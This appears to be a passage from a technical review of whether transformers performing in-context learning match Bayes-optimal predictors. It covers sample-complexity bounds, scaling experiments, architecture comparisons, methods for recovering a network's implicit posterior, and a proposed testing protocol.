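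Wu and colleagues also bound the number of training tasks the single layer needs when each task provides one sequence. In the worst case, the excess error over the best Γ after N tasks is about d²/N, up to constants and logarithms, because Γ has d² entries. If most of the input variance lies in a few directions, d² is replaced by an effective number of entries, which can be much smaller. In 8 dimensions, d² is 64, so thousands of tasks should be enough, whereas Garg and colleagues trained their 12-layer network on 32 million.

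Their experiments agree with the trend but don't test the bound closely. With 200 examples per prompt in 100 dimensions, the layer approached ridge regression as the number of tasks rose from 10 to 100,000. For these inputs, the simplified bound assumes many more than 8 million tasks, the cube of the prompt length. The error of a three-layer transformer trained in 20 dimensions also approached ridge regression's as the number of tasks grew. But the variances of the input coordinates fell as 1, 1/16, 1/81 and so on, so the first coordinate had 92% of the total variance and the problem was nearly one-dimensional.

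The theory also doesn't cover memorization, because a layer with one fixed matrix cannot store a list of tasks. In transformers that can store such a list, extra capacity raises the task-diversity threshold.

Wakayama and Suzuki cover a much wider range of tasks, including mixtures of nonlinear families. They consider training on N prompts of p examples each. Up to constants and logarithms, they bound the gap to Bayes by

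m^(−2α/D) + m/(pN) + 1/N.

Here m is the number of features that the network computes from each example, D is the input dimension plus one, and α, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly the Bayes-optimal prediction varies with the prompt. More features allow a closer approximation but take more data to train, and the 1/N term reflects how many different tasks the network has seen. With the best choice of m, the bound becomes

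(pN)^(−2α/(D + 2α)) + 1/N.

This falls slowly in high dimensions. The next table shows how many times more training examples it takes to halve the first term when α = 1.

| Input dimension | Increase in pN |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times |
| 3 | 8 times |
| 8 | 45 times |
| 20 | about 2,900 times |

These figures are upper limits for any problem that satisfies the smoothness condition. Linear regression has much more structure than the condition requires, so a network could learn it far faster.

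The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The network gives every example equal attention. It averages the features of the examples and passes the average and the new input to a feed-forward network.
- The inputs and the task functions are bounded, which excludes Gaussian regression unless the extremes are cut off.
- Changing one of k examples changes the Bayes-optimal prediction by an amount of order 1/k at most.
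- Training finds the weights with the lowest training loss, so the bound leaves out optimization failures.

The condition on single examples fails for noiseless regression when the number of examples is close to the dimension, because one nearly redundant example can then change the least-squares solution a lot. Equal attention also can't use the order of the examples, so it doesn't work for Markov chains or other sequences where order matters.

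Averaging also discards the number of examples, as in the networks of Cannella and colleagues. With prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.25, the single example (1, 1) gives a posterior mean of 0.8 and four copies of it give 0.94, but the averaged features are the same. It is therefore hard to see how one such network could come arbitrarily close to the Bayes-optimal predictor at every prompt length, which the bound implies it can.

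To test whether the trend holds for ordinary transformers, Wakayama and Suzuki trained a GPT-2 network, which uses softmax attention, on a mixture of linear and nonlinear functions with an exact posterior. The gap generally fell as they increased either the number of prompts or the prompt length. A formula modelled on the bound explained 91% of the variation in the gap, while formulas using only the number of prompts or only their length explained 3% and 2% respectively. The fit is good evidence that both quantities matter, but not that they matter mainly through their product, because Wakayama and Suzuki did not try a formula with a separate exponent for each.

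### Visible and hidden structure

Feder and Urbanke tested the effect of size on their two-chain sources. For the known code, they trained one network with 2 layers and 544,000 weights and two with 4 layers and 3.45 million weights, all on 6.4 million sequences with the same learning-rate schedule. The largest gap at any tested prompt length fell from 0.124 bits with two layers to 0.044 and 0.049 bits with four, probably because of the larger size. The four-layer networks also had twice the width and twice as many attention heads, so the improvement can't be attributed to depth alone.

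For the hidden code, the two-layer networks ended 0.143 and 0.134 bits above the oracle after 1,024 symbols, compared with about 0.040 for the eight-layer networks and 0.0378 for the Bayes-optimal predictor. But the eight-layer networks had 48 times as many weights, trained on four times as many sequences, and used a different learning-rate schedule. Because Feder and Urbanke changed all three together, this comparison doesn't show which of them narrowed the gap.

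Their intermediate runs help a little. The table gives the gap to Bayes after 1,024 symbols, in bits.

| Network | Training sequences | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 6.4 million | 0.105 | 0.096 |
| 2 layers | 25.6 million | 0.091 | 0.082 |
| 4 layers | 6.4 million | 0.071 | 0.037 |
| 4 layers | 25.6 million | 0.069 | 0.019 |
| 8 layers | 25.6 million | 0.0024 | 0.0018 |

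Feder and Urbanke expect the gap to fall in inverse proportion to the number of training sequences if the network can represent the Bayes-optimal predictor, and to stall if it can't. Quadrupling the data reduced the two-layer network's gap by only 14%, which they interpret as a floor set by the network's capacity.

The four-layer results show why that inference is risky. Two runs differed only in their random starting weights and training samples, but with more data the gap halved in one run and barely changed in the other. The second run ended with a gap of 0.019, so a four-layer network can get at least that close to Bayes, and most of the first run's gap of 0.069 must come from training. The two-layer networks could have stalled for the same reason.

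The learning rate may have contributed. Feder and Urbanke continued training the smaller networks at the final rate of their original schedule, a tenth of its peak, and smaller steps make a network less likely to escape a poor solution. For the eight-layer networks, they lowered the rate gradually over the whole run. The gap of these networks more than halved between 12.8 and 25.6 million sequences, from 0.0057 to 0.0024 in the first run. Some of that fall may be due to the learning rate rather than the added data, even though it resembles the proportional fall expected from doubling the data. The rate was still more than half its peak at 12.8 million sequences, and lowering it usually reduces the loss even without much new information.

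The gap also depends on prompt length. Between the two-layer networks at 6.4 million sequences and the eight-layer ones, the gap after 1,024 symbols fell by a factor of about 50, but the gap summed over the whole sequence fell only by a factor of about 12, from more than 105 bits to about 9. Most of the remaining gap is at shorter prompts, where the posterior is still spread over many codes. Comparing networks only at the end of the sequence therefore makes the large ones look closer to the Bayes-optimal predictor than they are overall.

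### Transformers, recurrent networks and feed-forward networks

Some architectures may be unable to reach a small gap at any practical size. Agarwal and colleagues propose that Bayesian prediction on sequences needs up to three abilities: accumulating evidence, carrying a belief forward while the hidden state changes, and retrieving an earlier item by its content. They trained several architectures on tasks chosen to test these abilities separately, but ran a regression task with only two.

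| Task and measure | Transformer | Mamba | LSTM | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled symbols, entropy error in bits | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 1.85 |
| Hidden Markov model, entropy error in bits | 0.049 | 0.024 | 0.411 | 0.40 |
| Recall of pairs, accuracy | 100% | 97.8% | 0.5% | Chance |
| Regression, KL divergence in nats | 0.034 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.22 |

On shuffled symbols, the three sequence architectures do almost equally well, because a predictor only has to remember which of the 20 outputs are used up and which pairs it has seen, and a recurrent memory can hold that. The feed-forward network seems to have learned nothing from the prompt. If inputs can repeat within a sequence, as they do in some tests, a predictor that always gives all 20 symbols equal probability also scores about 1.85.

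On hidden Markov models, a shortage of weights does not explain the LSTM's large error, because it had 4.77 million weights and the transformer had 2.7 million. Mamba's twofold advantage over the transformer is less informative, because tuning the transformer for this task cut its error about 650-fold, and Mamba might also have improved with tuning.

**Recall of pairs.** Each sequence lists cue-target pairs, with each cue and target drawn from 256 possibilities, and then asks for the targets of three cues. The Bayes-optimal predictor is always right, so every mistake is part of the gap, although accuracy can't be converted into bits. The transformer reached 100% accuracy by its twelfth pass through the training data, while Mamba reached 97.8% after 30 passes. The LSTM stayed at chance (0.4%). Agarwal and colleagues give the number of pairs as 16 in one place and 64 in another, and the stated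 length of 137 tokens fits 64 better. The number affects how hard the task was for a recurrent network, which must store every pair before it knows which ones it will need.

**Regression.** With no recurrent networks in the comparison, this task shows only that the transformer does better than a feed-forward network.

The results support the claim that attention has an advantage in retrieval by content. They are weaker evidence that an LSTM cannot carry a belief forward, since Hu and colleagues' recurrent network did so on a single fixed model. Reading new transition probabilities from each prompt may be harder for an LSTM. Agarwal and colleagues used one training procedure per task for all architectures, so a different learning rate could also change the outcome.

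### Varying size, data and optimization separately

The missing experiment would vary size, data and optimization one at a time and score every network against an exact posterior. Feder and Urbanke's hidden-code task suits this because all three factors seem to matter there. Their version has 259 million possible codes, so the exact forecast takes a lot of computation. A version with chains of 2 and 4 states would have 8 symbols and only 8!/(2! × 4!) = 840 codes, few enough to compute the exact forecast for millions of sequences.

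The experiment would vary depth, width and the number of training sequences one at a time. Each run would have its own complete learning-rate schedule, and each condition would start from perhaps ten random initializations. The smallest gap among the ten runs would be an upper bound on the gap that the network's size imposes, and the spread among them would show how much the gap depends on luck in optimization.

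Some of the small networks should also train directly on the exact Bayes forecast instead of the sampled next symbol. This removes the randomness in the training target, and using unlimited fresh sequences largely rules out data shortage as a cause of the gap. If a two-layer network still stalled at the same gap from every random initialization, size would be the most likely reason. If the gap disappeared, the two-layer floor in the existing results would be a training failure.

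The approximation view predicts that the smallest gap at each size keeps falling towards zero as the networks grow. If this gap levelled off above zero while size, data and the number of starts all increased, that would be evidence that the networks had learned a different algorithm.

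## What a match with Bayes shows, and how to test for one

Even if the gap to Bayes keeps falling as networks grow, researchers will still have to decide what a small gap proves. If the gap were exactly zero on the training prior, the network's predictive distribution would equal the exact one on every prompt that can occur under that prior. But measured gaps are never exactly zero, and many tests use prompts from other distributions. How far a network can depart from Bayes despite a close match therefore depends on which kind of agreement a study tests.

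### Five kinds of agreement

The table ranks them from weakest to strongest.

| What agrees | What a close match can still hide |
|---|---|
| Average loss | Errors in different directions, or large errors on a few prompts |
| Individual predictions | Errors at inputs nobody queried, and the spread of the prediction |
| Implied weights | The spread, and any nonlinear part of the network's answers |
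| Full predictive distribution | Beliefs about the task that give the same forecast now but not later |
| Beliefs about the task | The steps by which the network arrives at them |

Two predictors can have the same average loss on a task and still disagree on every prompt. For a coin whose bias has a uniform prior, the Bayes-optimal predictor assigns probability 2/3 to the side that came up on the first toss, while a contrarian predictor assigns it 1/3. If the coin is fair, both have an expected loss of 1.085 bits on the second toss, though they disagree after heads and after tails, the only possible prompts. Their losses differ when averaged over coins drawn from the prior. A side that came up once then comes up again with probability 2/3, so the expected loss is 0.918 bits for the Bayes-optimal predictor and 1.252 for the contrarian.

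Even on the full prior, equal gaps do not imply equal predictions. In regression, a network that always predicts 0.1 above the posterior mean and one that always predicts 0.1 below it both have a gap of 0.01 but differ by 0.2 on every prompt. A small gap can also come from large errors on a few prompts. An average gap of 0.001 nats may be 0.001 on every prompt, or 0.1 on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest.

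Comparing predictions prompt by prompt shows when a network matches Bayes only on average. Agarwal and colleagues plotted the network's entropy step by step for eight separate shufflings, and in each one it dropped when a new pair eliminated an option. Eight sequences are a small sample, but they rule out a match that exists only in the average.

For two linear functions and standard normal inputs, the average squared difference between the predictions equals the squared distance between the weight vectors. A careful comparison of predictions therefore already measures that distance, so implied weights are less of an improvement on loss curves than they seem, although Panwar and colleagues treat them as stronger evidence. Implied weights are more useful for locating an error, since they show which coordinates are wrong.

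### Different beliefs behind the same prediction

Aswadi and colleagues illustrate the limits of all these comparisons with a regression that has two weights and a single example, x = (1, 1) with y = 1. They compare a Gaussian prior with a *spike-and-slab* prior, which gives each weight a sizeable chance of being exactly zero and spreads the remaining probability widely. Both posteriors have mean (0.5, 0.5), so both give a mean prediction of 0 at the new input (1, −1). But the predictive distribution at that input has one peak under the Gaussian prior and two under the spike-and-slab prior.

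A simplified version without noise shows where the two peaks come from. Exactly one of the two weights is non-zero, with a standard normal value. Given the example, the weight vector is equally likely to be (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the output at (1, −1) is either 1 or −1. Under a Gaussian prior on both weights, the same output is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. A network trained with squared error should output 0 in both cases. At the input (1, 1), the full predictive distributions are also the same, because the output is certain to be 1 under both priors.

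The means are equal only because the example is symmetric. After x = (1, 2) and y = 2, the posterior mean is (0.4, 0.8) under the Gaussian prior and (0.62, 0.69) under the simplified one. A comparison over many random prompts would therefore distinguish the two priors.

With coins, two different priors can give the same forecasts on every prompt below a certain length. For example, one prior gives the bias θ equal probability of being 0.2 or 0.8, and another is smooth and almost flat, with density proportional to (θ(1 − θ))^(−1/9). The two have the same mean, variance and skewness, so their forecasts agree on every prompt of up to two tosses.

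| Heads in a row | Forecast, two possible biases | Forecast, smooth prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 0.765 | 0.765 |
| 3 | 0.791 | 0.814 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.925 |

Before any toss, the smooth prior gives a probability of about 37% to biases between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other prior gives them none. Only longer prompts reveal the difference. A network that matched the exact forecast on every prompt of every length would also have the right prior. Its forecasts would determine the probability of every sequence, and for tasks like these only one prior produces those probabilities. But tests only cover prompts up to some length, and they sample few of the possible prompts.

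### Recovering beliefs from continuations

Aswadi and colleagues' remedy is to let the network extend the prompt itself. They use a technique from Bayesian statistics called *predictive Monte Carlo*:

1. Choose a prompt. An empty prompt gives the network's implicit prior instead of a posterior.
2. Draw the next output at random from the network's predictive distribution and append it to the prompt. In regression, first draw a new input from the known input distribution.
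3. Repeat the second step until the sequence is long.
4. Estimate the task from the whole sequence. For coins and urns this is the frequency of each outcome, for regression the least-squares weights, and for Markov chains the transition frequencies.
5. Go back to the original prompt and start again, many times over. The collected estimates are approximate samples from the network's posterior.

For example, with a uniform prior and one observed head, the Bayes-optimal predictor forecasts heads with probability 2/3. If the next flip sampled from this forecast is heads, the forecast rises to 3/4; otherwise it falls to 1/2. Later samples change the forecast less and less, so each continuation settles at its own frequency of heads. Across many continuations, these frequencies follow the exact posterior density, 2θ, where θ is the probability of heads.

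Aswadi and colleagues first tried the method on a small network trained on coins with a uniform prior. For a prompt of 32 tosses with 5 heads, they drew 1,000 continuations of 450 tosses. The estimates closely followed the exact posterior, and those from an empty prompt followed the uniform prior. Because the continuations are finite, even the exact predictor's frequency of heads would differ from the underlying bias by about 0.018, which is small next to the posterior's standard deviation of 0.064.

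The method draws samples from the network's predictions, so the network must output a whole distribution. The regression networks of Garg and colleagues and of Raventós and colleagues output only a single number. Aswadi and colleagues therefore trained their own networks with log loss, dividing the output range into 256 bins. They also restricted attention so that each query could use only complete input-output pairs. In decision problems, a standard design similarly cannot generate continuations from its own predictive distribution, and *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) proposes two variants that can.

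### What the recovered beliefs look like

The main experiments used short lists of training tasks, for which the memorizing and generalizing predictors have very different posteriors.

| Setting | Tasks on the list | Prompt from a listed task | Prompt from a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with 8 weights, 8 examples | 8 | Memorizing posterior | Neither posterior |
| Urns with 12 types of ball, 16 draws | 8 | Memorizing posterior | Memorizing posterior |
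| Markov chains with 10 symbols, 8 symbols seen | 4 | Memorizing posterior, looser match | Memorizing posterior, looser match |

In all three settings, the implicit prior matched the list. As the list got longer, the recovered posterior moved from the memorizing posterior to the generalizing one. At intermediate lengths, it approached the generalizing posterior during training and later moved back toward the memorizing one. The task-diversity threshold and transient generalization are therefore not artifacts of comparing mean predictions.

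For urns, the shift with list length appeared in the recovered posteriors but not in the next-ball forecasts, which covered only the first 16 draws. Aswadi and colleagues attribute this to the network behaving more like the memorizing predictor early in a sequence. That could also affect the method, because the network itself generates 239 of the 255 balls used for each posterior estimate. If the network's predictions follow the list early and the generating prior later, the estimates mostly reflect its later behaviour and may not describe its posterior at ball 16.

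The match may be looser for Markov chains for several reasons. Aswadi and colleagues point out that a network with about 100,000 parameters has to track 90 free probabilities, and that their reference posteriors leave out the evidence in the first symbol. The length of the continuations probably matters as well. A sequence of 408 symbols visits each of the 10 states about 41 times, and the estimate adds one to every transition count. The largest probability in a row of the transition matrix, typically about 0.3, is therefore estimated at about 0.26 even if the network is perfect.

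### The condition nobody has verified

For coins, urns and regression, the estimates are samples from a posterior only if the sequences the network generates are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering a sequence does not change its probability. De Finetti's theorem then guarantees that the sequence behaves as if someone had drawn a task once and generated every output from it. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) calls a transformer with this property in-context exchangeable and stresses that the theorem applies only to such transformers. Markov chains need a related condition, that a sequence's probability depends only on its first symbol and its transition counts.

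The exact predictor meets the condition automatically, but a trained network only approximates it. Panwar and colleagues found that shuffling the examples left a regression network's performance unchanged. This is encouraging, but their result concerns average error, not the probabilities of the network's own sequences.

A weaker requirement is the *martingale property*, under which the forecast expected after one more draw must equal the current forecast. For a coin with a uniform prior, the forecast of heads is 2/3 after one head, 3/4 after two heads and 1/2 after a head and a tail. The property holds because 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. If a network instead forecasts 0.70, 0.80 and 0.50 in these cases, its expected next forecast after one head is 0.71, so its forecasts drift towards heads. Over hundreds of steps, such drift can take a continuation far from the network's forecast at the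 prompt.

Some trained models fail this test. According to Aswadi and colleagues, earlier researchers found violations in large language models and in TabPFN, a transformer trained on made-up tables to make predictions on real ones. The method may tolerate some drift that dies out, and *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that drift can be transient when language models answer the same question repeatedly. Checking that the drift dies out fast enough is hard, and for TabPFN the tests need so many samples that the results have been inconclusive.

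Aswadi and colleagues verified none of these conditions for their own networks. They argue that a match with a known posterior is enough to certify the result. That is reasonable for the listed tasks, but it means the method is most reliable where an exact answer already exists. On regression prompts from new tasks, the recovered posterior matched neither reference, and Aswadi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the network has different beliefs there or the condition fails. Different beliefs are plausible, because a network trained on 8 tasks almost never sees such prompts and its training loss hardly constrains its answers to them. But for the same reason, the condition is just as likely to fail there.

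### Faults that distort a comparison

**Matching entropy.** On the hidden Markov task, different forecasts can easily have the same entropy. For example, (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) have identical entropy but a KL divergence of 0.275 nats. Agarwal and colleagues, who score networks mainly by entropy, acknowledge that this can happen in general but argue that their tasks leave little room for it. They checked whole distributions for their main transformers, so the problem doesn't affect those results. However, their comparison with Mamba and the LSTM on this task uses only entropy.

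When another transformer stands in for the Bayes-optimal predictor, as in the feature-set experiments of Panwar and colleagues, agreement shows only that the two networks are about equally good. Comparing with an oracle instead makes a network look worse than it is. On the hidden-code task of Feder and Urbanke, reporting only the loss above the oracle would make the better eight-layer network's shortfall from the Bayes-optimal predictor look about twenty times larger than it is.

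When the list of tasks is long, the memorizing and generalizing priors are almost the same, and Aswadi and colleagues note that the distances from the network's prior to each become hard to tell apart. Suppose a network is 0.010 from the generalizing predictor and 0.012 from the memorizing one, and the two predictors are 0.005 apart. Calling the network generalizing would overstate the evidence, because it is further from both predictors than they are from each other.

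**Single training runs.** Aswadi and colleagues trained one network per condition. In the hidden-code experiment of Feder and Urbanke, the final gaps of two four-layer networks with identical settings differed by more than fifty times the standard error of either. Narrow error bars from a large test set therefore don't measure variation between training runs. Agarwal and colleagues checked for this variation by repeating their hidden Markov experiment with five random seeds, and found nearly identical error curves.

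**Averages over prompt length.** Feder and Urbanke expect the gap between the transformer and the Bayes-optimal predictor to peak at intermediate prompt lengths. The exact forecast is close to the prior's for short prompts and to the observed frequencies for long ones. In between, it depends on the data in the most complicated way. The gap peaked after 32 tokens for their two-layer network on the known code, after 128 for one on the uniform-base source, and at 256 on the hidden code.

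### A test procedure

The following procedure avoids these faults. It borrows several steps from Feder and Urbanke, who give the most complete protocol.

1. State the prior and derive the exact predictor. If it needs numerical integration or sampling, compute it twice with different settings and report a bound on the error. Feder and Urbanke required the bound for their sampled references to be below 0.0033 bits and below a quarter of the standard error across sequences.
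2. Compute the distances between all candidate predictors, such as the memorizing and generalizing ones, at every prompt length. Test at the lengths where they differ, and report these distances next to the network's.
3. Train at least five networks per condition from different random starts. Choose the checkpoint before testing, and report the gap of every run.
4. Draw new test sequences from the full training prior and leave out any used during development. Report the gap at each prompt length, its sum over the sequence and its largest value, with paired standard errors.
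5. Estimate the gap a second way, as the average KL divergence from the exact forecast to the network's. The two estimates should agree within sampling error.
6. Report the median gap per prompt and the gap on the worst 1% of prompts. For a network that outputs only a mean, report the distance to the posterior mean and state that the spread is untested.
7. Check exchangeability directly. After the same prompt, compare the network's probability for "a, then b" with its probability for "b, then a". For Markov chains, compare longer continuations that contain the same transitions in a different order.
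8. Sample continuations from the network, and report their number, their length and the estimator. Then run the same procedure, with the same length, on the exact predictor. The difference between its estimates and the true posterior is the error that the method would produce with a perfect network.

Pairing the losses in the fourth step makes the estimate of the gap much more precise. In one eight-layer run on the hidden code, the standard error was 0.0005 bits for the network's loss above the oracle and 0.0004 bits for the exact predictor's. Treating the two losses as independent would give the gap a standard error of about 0.0006 bits. Subtracting one from the other within each sequence gave 0.00016 bits. Without pairing, that precision would have taken roughly 16 times as many test sequences.

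The fifth step can be even more precise. For the coin network with two possible biases, the paired loss difference over 256 tosses was 0.0017 ± 0.0013 bits. Summing the same network's KL divergences gives 0.0024 bits, with an error of about 2%. For the uniform prior, the two estimates are −0.0002 ± 0.0014 and 0.0031 bits, a little over two standard errors apart. A difference of this size can occur by chance, but a larger one would suggest a mistake in the reference predictor or the test data.

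Aswadi and colleagues do not run the control in the eighth step. They compare the network's estimates with samples drawn directly from the reference posteriors. For Markov chains, the control would show how much of the looseness in the match comes from short continuations and smoothing.

### Predictions made in advance

Feder and Urbanke concede that equal loss does not prove that a network computes a posterior, but they think predictions made in advance, like those for the scrambled code and the changed source, are a harder test. Any of these predictions could have turned out wrong, and none of them uses constants fitted to the network's behaviour, unlike the training-time formula of Wurgaft and colleagues.

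The reply is good, but when the source is altered, a matching loss no longer guarantees matching forecasts. Two predictors can then have the same loss and still disagree on every prompt, like the two coin predictors on a fair coin. In the scrambled-code test, the network and the exact predictor could each have a loss about 2.3 bits above the oracle's for different reasons. Measuring the KL divergence between their forecasts on the same altered sequences would show whether they make the same mistake.

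A close enough match of the full distribution is enough evidence for a claim that concerns only the function from prompts to predictions, such as that of Agarwal and colleagues. Feder and Urbanke also hypothesize about the internal steps, proposing that attention gathers the counts and feed-forward layers turn them into a forecast. To test this, they suggest comparing the network's attention patterns and internal activations with the counts that the exact predictor needs, one source at a time. Unlike a comparison of outputs, this test could distinguish a network that keeps those counts from one that reaches the same forecasts some other way.
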